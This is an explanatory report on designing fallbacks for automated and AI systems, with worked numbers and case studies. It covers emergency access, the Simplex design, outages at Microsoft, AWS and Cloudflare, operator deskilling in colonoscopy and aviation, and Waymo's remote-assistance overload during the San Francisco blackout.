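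A rough calculation shows when that choice makes sense. Suppose an emergency route would save a company four hours of outage once every five years, and each hour costs $500,000. The route then saves an average of $400,000 a year. If a break-in through it would cost $100 million, the route is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of a break-in by less than 0.4 percentage points.

Facebook's defence is reasonable for its locked buildings and routers, but it doesn't cover everything that went wrong. The company could have recovered faster, without weakening that security, if it had had an out-of-band network that survived the failure or diagnostic tools that didn't need DNS.

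The usual safeguards make emergency access harder to misuse. An outage can defeat each of them as well.

| Safeguard | Protection | Possible problem in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Access expires after a set time | An attacker can't keep using it | The repair takes longer, and the system that renews access is down |
| Two people must approve its use | One stolen login is not enough | Nobody can phone the second person |
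| The keys are offline, for example in a safe | An attacker can't steal them over the network | The safe is hours away, or the keys are out of date |
| The system records every use | Reviewers can find misuse afterwards | The recording system is down |

A company can solve most of these problems in advance. It can base the time limit on its longest plausible repair, give both approvers phones on another network, and keep keys in more than one place. It can write records to the machine under repair and copy them elsewhere later. It can also give up one safeguard and keep the others, as Google does when it waives a colleague's approval during a lockout.

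Use of the emergency route should also alert the security team immediately. Because the route is rarely used, the team has good reason to suspect an attack if someone uses it when there is no incident.

The decision is harder during an outage, because engineers may not yet know whether an attacker caused it. Less than 80 minutes after the failed change at Rogers, its technology chief warned his counterparts at Bell and Telus about possible cyberattacks. An attacker might also cause an outage to make a company relax its security. Emergency access should therefore give each engineer only the permissions needed for the repair. Meta tries to do this by applying its services' existing access rules to its emergency tools. But the permission checks must also work during the outage, or they become another hidden dependency.

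### When the repair assistant is down too

An AI assistant that helps with repairs adds its own dependencies to the recovery route. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents that investigate incidents and sometimes fix them without a person. These agents read logs, measurements and data about how systems depend on each other before they suggest a cause, so they need all those sources, as well as their model, to be available. If an agent runs on the cloud that has failed, engineers may lose it along with the service they want to repair.

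Two incidents in 2026 show how a single supplier's failure can affect both a system and its recovery route. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) covers an incident on 25 February that affected the Claude website, the API that companies build into their own products, and the coding agent Claude Code. The incident lasted 22 minutes from the first notice to the last. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, reports that an outage on 2 June also hit both Claude Code and the API.

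These incidents show that a supplier's API and its coding agent can fail together, but not that this slowed any company's repairs. There seems to be no detailed public report of an outage prolonged by a missing AI assistant, perhaps because engineers can still work without the assistant or because companies have not looked for the effect.

GitHub's three types of dependency apply here too. A repair procedure may call a model directly. It may use a log viewer that recently gained an AI summary and hangs when the model doesn't respond. Or it may call a second supplier's model through a gateway that runs on the failed cloud. Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm, recommends recording the whole chain of dependencies, including the model's supplier, its cloud and region, DNS, the sign-in system and any gateway.

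A repair can also come to depend on an AI model through the approval process. Cloudflare uses AI reviewers to check all its code against its engineering rules, and a person must also review any code that may break a rule. This could catch the kind of mistake that caused its 2025 outages. But if an urgent fix has to wait for the AI review and the model is down, engineers need a way to get approval from a person instead. Cloudflare does not describe how it handles that case.

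A company can look for these dependencies with GitHub's method. Engineers can put their repair tools in a separate group, block the AI supplier's address for that group only, and work through a repair. If a log viewer freezes or a fix gets stuck waiting for approval, they have found a dependency to remove before the supplier's next outage.

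## When should control pass to a fallback, and can the switch make the failure worse?

A fallback that shares no dependencies with the main system can still fail to help if the switch comes too late or if the failed system's work overloads it. Designers of aircraft and robots worry most about switching too late, because a machine in motion can't wait for help. Operators of large web services often face overloaded fallbacks, as Microsoft did on 12 November 2026.

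### The Simplex design

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to use software that nobody can fully verify. His design, called Simplex, has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but may contain faults;
- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have verified;
- a monitor, which lets the complex controller run and switches to the simple one while the simple one can still recover.

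Sha illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list using a fast method that may have bugs, then checks the result. If the list is out of order, or the fast method takes too long, the program sorts it again with a slow method that engineers have proved correct. He also cites the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the older, well-tried control rules of the 747.

Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the monitor, and they don't need to know how the complex controller might fail. This makes the design attractive for neural networks and other controllers learned from data.

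### How early the switch must come

A moving machine's monitor has to act before anything goes wrong, because the machine can't redo a bad movement the way a program can check a list and re-sort it before anyone uses it. Engineers therefore work out the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe, allowing for the time the switch takes.

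Take a car whose simple controller can only brake in a straight line. If it travels at speed *v*, the switch takes *t* seconds and the brakes slow it at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of

v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and 40 metres while braking, so the monitor has to switch at least 50 metres before the obstacle.

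| Speed | Delay | Braking | Latest point for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 5 m/s² | 70 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 2.5 m/s² (slippery road) | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 105 m |

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop. When it is 30 metres from a wall, it is undamaged and all its instruments may look normal, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A monitor that waits for a visible failure will therefore switch to the fallback too late. Even a monitor that tracks the distance to the wall needs a margin. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels two metres between checks, so the monitor has to start braking once the car is within 52 metres of the wall.

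The region is reliable only if the assumptions behind it are correct. If engineers set the monitor for braking at 5 m/s² and the road allows only 2.5 m/s², a car that switches at 50 metres will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Engineers could add a large margin so that the car switches at 100 metres, but it would then brake for many obstacles that the complex controller would have steered around. The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it returns control as soon as the car re-enters the region, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds.

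Desai, Ghosh and colleagues tested a version of the design on drones in *SOTER* (2019). In one trial, a flight controller built with machine learning usually followed a figure-of-eight path closely but sometimes strayed dangerously far from it. In a longer test, they flew a simulated drone with their complete software for 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres. A simple controller took over and avoided a likely failure 109 times. The complex controllers were in control for more than 96% of the flight, so the protection reduced performance only slightly.

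The drone still crashed 34 times, and each time the simple controller had not started in time. Desai and colleagues blame the computer's ordinary operating system, which does not guarantee when a program will run, and they expect a real-time system to prevent such crashes. In the car example, this is like engineers assuming that the delay *t* is 0.5 seconds when it is occasionally two seconds, which moves the latest safe point from 50 metres to 80.

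### Where "safe" has no exact definition

Whether a car can stop can be calculated from a few numbers, but no formula can determine whether an AI agent's email to an angry customer is safe. That depends on what the customer already believes, what the contract promises and what the firm would be embarrassed to have said. Office work also often lacks a verified simple controller to fall back on. A firm can prove that a braking program brakes, but it has no equivalent program for negotiating with a supplier.

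Some parts of the work have exact limits, which engineers can treat much like the braking distance. Suppose a firm can tolerate a loss of $5,000 a day from an agent that makes payments of up to $400, and the agent may start three more payments before the monitor can stop it. The monitor must step in once the agent has paid out $3,800. Engineers can also limit how many records the agent changes, or forbid it to delete anything that has no backup. The severity score STRATUS uses to evaluate its repairs is another exact measure.

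For an email, the recoverable region ends when the agent sends it, so the text has to be checked before then. A second AI model can do this, but it often makes the same mistakes as the first, and agreement between the two models doesn't provide a guarantee comparable to Sha's verified controller. Many firms make a person the fallback instead, so it matters how long that person needs to take over.

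### Old settings, no component or no service

Most failures in a web service involve one component, and the engineers have to decide in advance what the rest of the system should do without it. After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare reviewed these decisions for every product that is critical to customers' traffic. Engineers have three main choices:

- *Fail stale*: keep the last known good configuration.
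- *Fail open*: continue without the component.
- *Fail closed*: stop the work that needs the component.

If Cloudflare's bot detector received another data file it could not read, it would now reject the file and keep using the old one. If it had no old file, it would fail open and let visitors through without a bot check.

That order makes sense for a bot detector. If a shop's website gets 10,000 visits an hour and 500 are from harmful bots, failing open lets in those 500 visits, while failing closed blocks 9,500 visits from people. Using an old file is better than either, because attackers don't change all their tactics in an hour.

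A fraud check on a firm's payments to its suppliers, by contrast, should fail closed. Suppose the firm makes 500 payments an hour, averaging $2,000, and one in 500 is fraudulent. If it pays without the check, it loses an average of $2,000 an hour, and much more if criminals learn that the check is down. If it holds the payments, suppliers who already wait 30 days for their money wait an hour longer. A shop's fraud check on card purchases falls between the two cases, because customers who can't pay may buy elsewhere. The shop could accept purchases under $50 without the check and hold the larger ones.

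Whether old data is acceptable depends on how quickly it becomes wrong. An hour-old list of blocked accounts is still mostly right, but an hour-old account balance is dangerous because a customer with $1,000 could withdraw it several times.

A program may need different fallbacks for different checks. Google's Service Control, whose crash caused the outage of June 2025, checks both usage limits and permissions. Letting requests through when the limit check fails means some customers briefly exceed their limits, but doing so when the permission check fails could show one customer's data to another.

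Engineers also have to check how the next program will treat a missing value. In Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, its older proxy software did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, which marks a request as almost certainly coming from a bot. Customers who had set Cloudflare to block bots therefore blocked human visitors. Although the proxy kept running without the bot-scoring component, the result for those visitors was the same as if it had failed closed.

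### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Some engineers prefer to have no fallback. Jacob Gabrielson of AWS argued for this in a 2006 internal paper, *Modes Considered Harmful*, and published a version of the argument in 2019 as *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*.

When a program on a single computer asks for memory and gets none, it may fall back to a slower kind of storage. The whole machine has probably run out of memory, so other programs may now be competing for the same slow storage. The programmer can fake one failed request in a test, but that doesn't recreate a machine that is out of memory. A bug in the fallback may therefore go unnoticed for years, until the people who wrote the fallback have forgotten how it works.

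These problems get worse with many machines, as Amazon found on its shopping site in about 2001. The site had begun to show delivery times next to products, sometimes for 25 or more on a page. The times came from a supply-chain database that could not handle so many requests, so engineers put a cache on each web server. If a cache failed, its server would query the database directly.

The fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the web servers stopped responding while they waited for it, which took down the whole site. Warehouses used the same database, so order fulfilment stopped worldwide. AWS argues that without the fallback, customers would only have lost the delivery times.

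If a cache answers 95% of lookups, the database receives only the other 5%, so losing every cache multiplies its load by 20. AWS adds in an article on caching that teams tend to shrink the database once a cache protects it, so it may no longer be able to handle all the lookups on its own, as it once did.

AWS prefers four alternatives:

- Improve the main path, for instance by moving to a more reliable database instead of adding a second one.
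- Return the error to the program that made the request, which can try again.
- Deliver data before anyone needs it. AWS sends login credentials to its customers' servers ahead of time, and they stay valid for many hours, so a break in delivery does not stop the servers.
- Run both paths all the time and choose between their answers at random, so that engineers soon notice if either one breaks.

Retries can also turn into a fallback. A service may go months with hardly any retries, then send thousands at once in a situation that nobody has tested. AWS therefore tracks how often its programs retry and alerts engineers when the rate rises. Engineers should do the same for fallbacks, because a working fallback can hide that the main path has been broken for weeks.

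AWS's case against fallbacks is persuasive when the fallback sends work to a smaller, shared system, but weaker when the fallback does less work. If Amazon's web servers had left the delivery times blank, the site would have stayed up and the database would have had fewer requests to answer. AWS defines a fallback as a different way to get the *same* result, so its criticism doesn't cover leaving the times out or Cloudflare's choice to let visitors through unchecked.

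A firm also can't improve a main path that someone else owns. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could not have kept the model running by writing better code. They needed another model, which is a fallback by AWS's definition.

Running both paths all the time can be expensive. A firm that sends a million requests a month to an AI model at two cents each pays $20,000, and would pay $40,000 to get every answer from two suppliers. Sending 5% of requests to the second supplier instead of the first adds almost nothing to the bill if their prices are similar. The firm would then notice an expired password or an incompatible prompt within hours, but it would not learn whether the second supplier could take 20 times as much traffic at short notice.

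AWS accepts that some systems need a fallback, and it exercises those fallbacks in production as often as it can. This practice matters more than whether a mechanism meets the definition of a fallback. AWS's stored credentials grow old during a failure, just as Cloudflare's bot file would. But a server uses its stored copy every day, whether or not new credentials are arriving, so it doesn't have to start behaving differently in an emergency.

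### Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026

Microsoft had followed much of this advice. ABP Live quotes the company's preliminary report in *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026). Microsoft 365 has two gateway systems, the servers through which users' requests reach services such as Teams and Outlook. The two systems have different designs and both carry live traffic, and many services can move from either one to the other. Even so, moving Teams between them helped bring down Exchange Online, the company's email service.

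The trouble began with a fix for the servers of one gateway, which Microsoft released gradually over several weeks starting in July 2026. The fix contained a defect that caused *lock contention*, in which many tasks wait for the same resource and work stalls. The defect was worse on newer servers, whose processors have more cores. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they ran mostly on older hardware with fewer cores and used a different mix of traffic. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without harm.

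According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions exposed the defect on 12 November:

- **Teams traffic.** At 01:07 UTC, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams requests to time out. Teams moved automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online uses.
- **Missing capacity.** Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. The final report attributes this to planned maintenance, while an executive's earlier statement blamed an unrelated problem from the day before.
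- **Peak demand.** At 16:20 UTC, about 15 hours after Teams had moved, the North American working day was at its busiest and servers began to fail.

Microsoft regards each of these conditions as normal and thinks its servers should handle even the combination. An invented example shows how the defect could change that. Suppose the gateway has 100 servers that run at 75% load at the daily peak, where 100% is the load at which the defect makes a server freeze. A healthy server could handle much more than that.

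| Conditions at the daily peak | Load on each working server |
|---|---|
| Normal | 75% |
| 14% of servers out | 87% |
| 15% more traffic | 86% |
| Both | 100.3% |

The last figure is 75 × 1.15 ÷ 0.86. Either condition alone leaves a comfortable margin, but together they push the load just over the limit. At a quieter hour, with a normal load of 50%, the same two conditions raise the load to only 67%, which is why the gateway could carry Teams for 15 hours without trouble. If engineers had been able to move Teams back before the North American morning, they would have removed one of the three conditions.

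Once servers began to freeze, Microsoft's traffic management sent their users to the remaining ones, as it normally does. In the example, the load on the other servers rises to 113% when 10 of the 86 working servers freeze, and to 201% when half have frozen. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, wrote that the failure had spread through the fleet in less than two hours and that more than 80% of servers were unresponsive at the worst point. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reproduces his statement. IBTimes UK specifies that the 80% figure refers to North American servers.

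Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of units and into regions to contain this kind of spread. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that the divisions failed because of "a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. When North America ran out of capacity, its traffic moved to other regions and overloaded those too.

#### Why recovery took a day

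Microsoft's engineers could not tell for about three hours whether they had a traffic surge or a server shortage. At 19:20 UTC they established that it was a shortage, according to El Cronista (2026).

Engineers could not simply restart the servers, because waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as soon as it came back. In the example, if 17 of the 86 servers are working and engineers restart five more, the load on each is still almost four times the limit. Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for a failure of this size. Its usual tools for reversing a change, including feature flags, could not quickly undo one that was several months old.

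The engineers therefore wrote an update that restored the old code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it from its frozen state, install the update, restart it again and put it back. They did this in large groups, sometimes more than half a region at once, so that enough repaired servers would return together to handle the traffic. By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, they had reversed the change on part of the capacity.

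365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) puts the end of the disruption at 16:10 UTC, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began. Microsoft declared the incident resolved 12 hours later, after clearing the backlog of email. It had extended its servers' time limit for retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours. No business email was permanently lost, but IBTimes UK reports that some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired.

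Outside measurements support Microsoft's account of how long the outage lasted. Kehoe (2026), who works for Downdetector's owner, Ookla, reports in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* that users submitted more than 7.7 million problem reports to the site in 60 hours. Hourly reports stayed at or above a fifth of their peak for about 20 hours, roughly twice as long as in any other large outage of the past year. Reports about Gmail also rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because people whose messages to Outlook users bounced thought their own email was broken.

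#### What the second gateway did

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered much earlier than email because they could move to the other gateway. Exchange Online had no second gateway. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, but calendars and other features that needed Exchange data did not.

The spare gateway therefore helped Teams twice, first during the routing problem and again during the outage, but the first failover made things worse for Exchange users. An engineer responsible only for Teams could have reviewed that failover and found nothing wrong, because the risk was to Exchange.

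The episode also shows a limit to AWS's advice to keep both paths in regular use. Microsoft describes moving Teams between gateways as a normal operation, but success on an ordinary night is little evidence that the move will work at the busiest hour, with 14% of servers missing and a new defect in the rest. Milder conditions had already caused trouble that year. Hill (2026), in *Microsoft Restores 365 Services After Hours of Disruption*, reports that Microsoft blamed an outage on 22 January on high load and reduced capacity during maintenance, made worse by another company's network problem. There is no evidence that the same gateway was involved.

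### Failures that outlast their trigger

An overloaded system does not always recover when the extra load goes away. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes how a *trigger*, such as a brief network fault, pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop then keeps it there after the trigger has gone.

Retries are a common cause of overload that continues after the original fault has ended. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 800. A network fault interrupts it for ten seconds. Users' programs retry each failed request once, so when the network recovers, the service receives up to 1,600 requests per second. It falls so far behind that almost every answer arrives after the user's program has stopped waiting. The program then sends the request again, which keeps the service overloaded.

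To break the loop, engineers have to bring new requests below 500 per second, because 500 requests and their 500 retries add up to the 1,000 that the service can handle. Returning to the normal 800 is not enough. Bronson and colleagues call a system *vulnerable* when it works well but a large enough trigger could push it into such a loop. This service is vulnerable above 500 requests per second. Companies often choose to run in that range because staying below it would mean paying for twice as many machines.

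Amazon's 2001 outage could easily have had a similar feedback loop, because empty caches can refill only from the database they are overloading. Microsoft's outage partly fits the pattern. Each frozen server increased the load on the others, and waiting traffic knocked out servers that engineers had just restarted. The outage also continued through the North American night, long after the traffic peak that triggered it. But a frozen server needed a restart regardless of traffic, so the defect would have prolonged the outage even without a feedback loop.

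Engineers can weaken these loops by limiting retries. With a limit of 10% of normal traffic, for example, the service above would receive at most 880 requests per second and recover by itself. Engineers can also use *load shedding*, in which servers quickly reject the requests they have no room for. If a fifth of the servers are working, they can then serve a fifth of the users properly instead of accepting everyone's requests and completing none.

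A failover also needs spare capacity at the sites that take over. If two sites share the traffic equally and either must be able to take all of it, neither can run above 50% of its capacity. With three sites, the limit is 67%, provided the two remaining sites split the extra traffic evenly. Maintenance lowers these limits. In the two-site case, if each site has 14% of its servers out, neither can run above 43% of its full capacity.

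Microsoft's planned repairs include load shedding, smaller failure zones, separate shares of gateway capacity for different traffic, and a change to how Teams responds to a failure, according to IBTimes UK and Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). In the example of 100 servers, if the gateway had used a reserved share to serve Exchange first at the peak and kept its 86 working servers at 95% load, it would have had room for only about 60% of the Teams traffic. Many Teams users would have seen errors, but email would have kept working.

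## Can people take over when the automation fails?

A firm that relies on people as its fallback needs enough of them to handle the extra work, and they must be available before the delay does harm. They need to be able to see what the automation was doing, and their tools must not depend on it. They must also still be able to do the job, which becomes less certain the longer the automation has done it for them.

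A person can be too slow to take over when the automation fails. The car in the braking example needed 50 metres to stop when the switch took half a second. It would need 200 metres if a distracted passenger took eight seconds to look up, understand the danger and press the pedal.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can increase rather than eliminate the problems with its human operators. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operators, who must also monitor the process and take over when the automatic control fails.

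People are bad at monitoring automation because they can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is also hard, because an operator who rarely controls the process by hand loses skill and starts without a clear picture of its current state. Bainbridge mentions operators of manual plants who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in during a failure doesn't have that time, and the failure is probably an unusual one, since the automation handles the usual ones.

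A firm may not notice for years that its operators are losing the skills to take over. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned the work by running it manually, but their successors never did. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

The argument also applies to office work. If an AI model answers 98% of customers' questions, the staff see only the other 2%, which are mostly the hardest, so new employees no longer have easy questions to learn from.

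### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

Some of the best data on whether skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer.

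*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

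The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so another change that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which would be expected if some of their early success was luck. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

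In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period, which fits poorly with the skill-loss explanation. Budzyń and colleagues take the gap between 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it as a sign that AI may look helpful in trials partly because doctors have got worse without it. But both rates would also have fallen if the doctors were busier or the new patients had fewer adenomas.

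In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

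| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill after they removed the AI. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had it, but their later results, adjusted for the mix of patients, were about the same as at the start.

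This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI and had time to readjust, while the Polish doctors were switching back and forth, which is closer to a sudden outage. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be real but temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

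Reviewers have not settled whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a survey of AI in this field, calls the studies inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study and treats that evidence as an early signal.

### Airline pilots in a simulator

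Doctors who look for polyps use one fairly narrow skill, while airline pilots have to control the aircraft and also keep track of where it is and what comes next. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler tested both abilities in pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, graded the flying, and asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

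The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks. Without the map display, they made more frequent and more serious mistakes in tracking the aircraft's position, choosing the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

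The study tested only 16 pilots and had no earlier tests of the same people, so it can't show how much skill each pilot had lost. But it fits Bainbridge's point that an operator needs both manual skill and an up-to-date understanding of the process. An office equivalent might be a clerk who still knows how to approve a refund but can't tell which of 300 refunds the agent had already paid.

### Waymo's blackout of 20 December 2025

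Even skilled people can't help if too many cases reach them at once. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo runs driverless taxis.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car that is unsure asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The agents give advice but don't drive the cars. Waymo (2026) told its California regulator that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours after lights began failing at noon. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number, and the agents fell behind. Fortune describes some cars stopped before intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped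 in the middle. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

The requests arrived close together because they had a common cause. On an ordinary day, one car may send a request because of roadworks and another because of a parked lorry, so the requests are spread out. The power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem, and they all had the same instructions about when to send a request. Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came five hours into the blackout, though 5 pm was about sunset.

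Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have mistaken stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and more than 96% of all stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to fetch the car. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

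In web-service terms, the cars failed closed. Waiting for an answer is safe for one car on a quiet street, but hundreds of waiting cars can block a city. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, noted in a commentary on the incident that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents may then have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

Waymo has not published how many remote agents were on duty the night of the blackout, so outsiders cannot tell how badly it was understaffed. In February 2026 it had about 70 on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often the assistants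 step in.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. As a rough estimate, if they had asked for help at every one, with requests spread evenly over six hours and each taking a minute to answer, they would have kept about 20 agents busy. That is a large share of 70 people who also serve other cities, and the real requests were concentrated towards the end.

Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there account for the outage and send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also alerts its staff. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described further training for its emergency-hotline staff and a triage system for urgent problems, but would not say when it would have more capacity. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the confirmation checks dated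 from its early deployment, when it was especially cautious.

Reducing the number of checks is a good solution if the agents nearly always said yes, but Waymo doesn't report how often they said no. The change also helps only with power cuts. An earthquake or a flood could cause some other problem that the whole fleet can't handle without the agents.

### How many people a failure needs

Suppose an automated system handles 1,000 cases an hour and normally sends 2% of them, or 20, to people. If each takes six minutes, a person can do ten an hour, so two people could just about keep up. The firm employs three to leave some slack.

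Suppose a system processes 1,000 cases an hour and normally sends 20 of them to three staff, who can each handle ten an hour. If a fault lowers the system's confidence and it sends them 60% of cases, they receive 600 an hour, which is enough work for 60 people. The three staff finish 30, so the backlog grows by 570 an hour and reaches 1,140 after two hours. When the system recovers, 20 new cases still arrive each hour, so the staff can clear only ten old ones. They need 114 hours to clear the backlog from a two-hour failure.

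Even 60 people may not be enough. If staff are out of practice and take nine minutes on each unfamiliar case instead of six, the firm needs 90.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

A firm's continuity plan may say only that staff will process cases manually. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". He writes about British financial firms, whose regulators require them to set an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption each important service can bear. In his view, human oversight counts as a fallback only if the firm staffs the manual process, keeps people who can do the work without the AI, and has them do it often enough. If the firm has closed the manual process down or let it decay, the fallback is "fictional", and the firm should treat the AI as a component it can't replace.

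One of his examples is a bank whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions. The bank can manage without the assistant as long as its contact centre can take all the calls. But because the assistant works well, the bank is tempted to cut the centre's staff, and at some point the centre can no longer take over. The assistant has not changed, and the bank's risk register may still list the centre as its fallback.

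Shelby offers an argument and invented cases, but no data on how many firms have such fallbacks. His rule is also a bit too strict, because a firm whose service can be down for three weeks may have time to hire and train temporary staff, and a good written procedure would help them a lot. But if the service can be down for only an hour, the procedure is nearly useless without people ready to follow it.

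The obvious objection to keeping backup staff is the cost. The firm in the example would need 100 people without automation and needs three with it. If each person costs $40 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, automation saves about $7.8 million a year in wages. Keeping another 57 people in case of a failure would cost about $4.6 million a year, more than half of the saving.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay does. If the system fails for ten hours a year, the 57 extra people would handle 5,700 cases that would otherwise have waited, at a cost of $800 per case. An ambulance service might pay that much to prevent late dispatches, though few firms would do so for late refunds.

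Full staffing would not keep people in practice either. On an ordinary day, 60 people would share 20 cases an hour, so each would get one every three hours.

### Arrangements in between

A firm can do less during a failure instead of keeping a full reserve. The table continues the example, with 600 cases an hour reaching people.

| Arrangement | People needed | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
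| Full service for every case | 60 | Nothing |
| A two-minute version of the work | 20 | Detail, such as a full check of their history |
| Only the urgent 5% | 5 | Everyone else waits |

The last row includes the work of sorting cases. If it takes ten seconds to decide whether a case is urgent, sorting 600 cases an hour takes 100 minutes of work, which requires nearly two people. Handling the 30 urgent cases requires three more. If the failed system normally does the sorting, the firm needs another way to tell which cases can't wait. It also has to work through the postponed cases later, unless it can return them to the automation.

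There is little evidence on how well these arrangements work. Waymo's suspension of its service, an extreme kind of reduced service, stopped the company from sending out more passengers. But it came almost an hour after the agents fell behind, and the cars already on the road still had to leave it. Waymo has published no results for its triage system. Shelby suggests keeping an old program as the reduced service. For example, a bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model could keep the rules up to date as a fallback. The rules would catch fewer suspicious payments, but they wouldn't need 60 people.

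Firms can also have people do some of the work manually all year. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. In the example, the firm could train 60 employees from other departments and have each handle cases for four hours a month. That would cost about $115,000 a year instead of $4.6 million. During a failure, their usual work would stop, and they could not help if the same failure had made their own departments busy.

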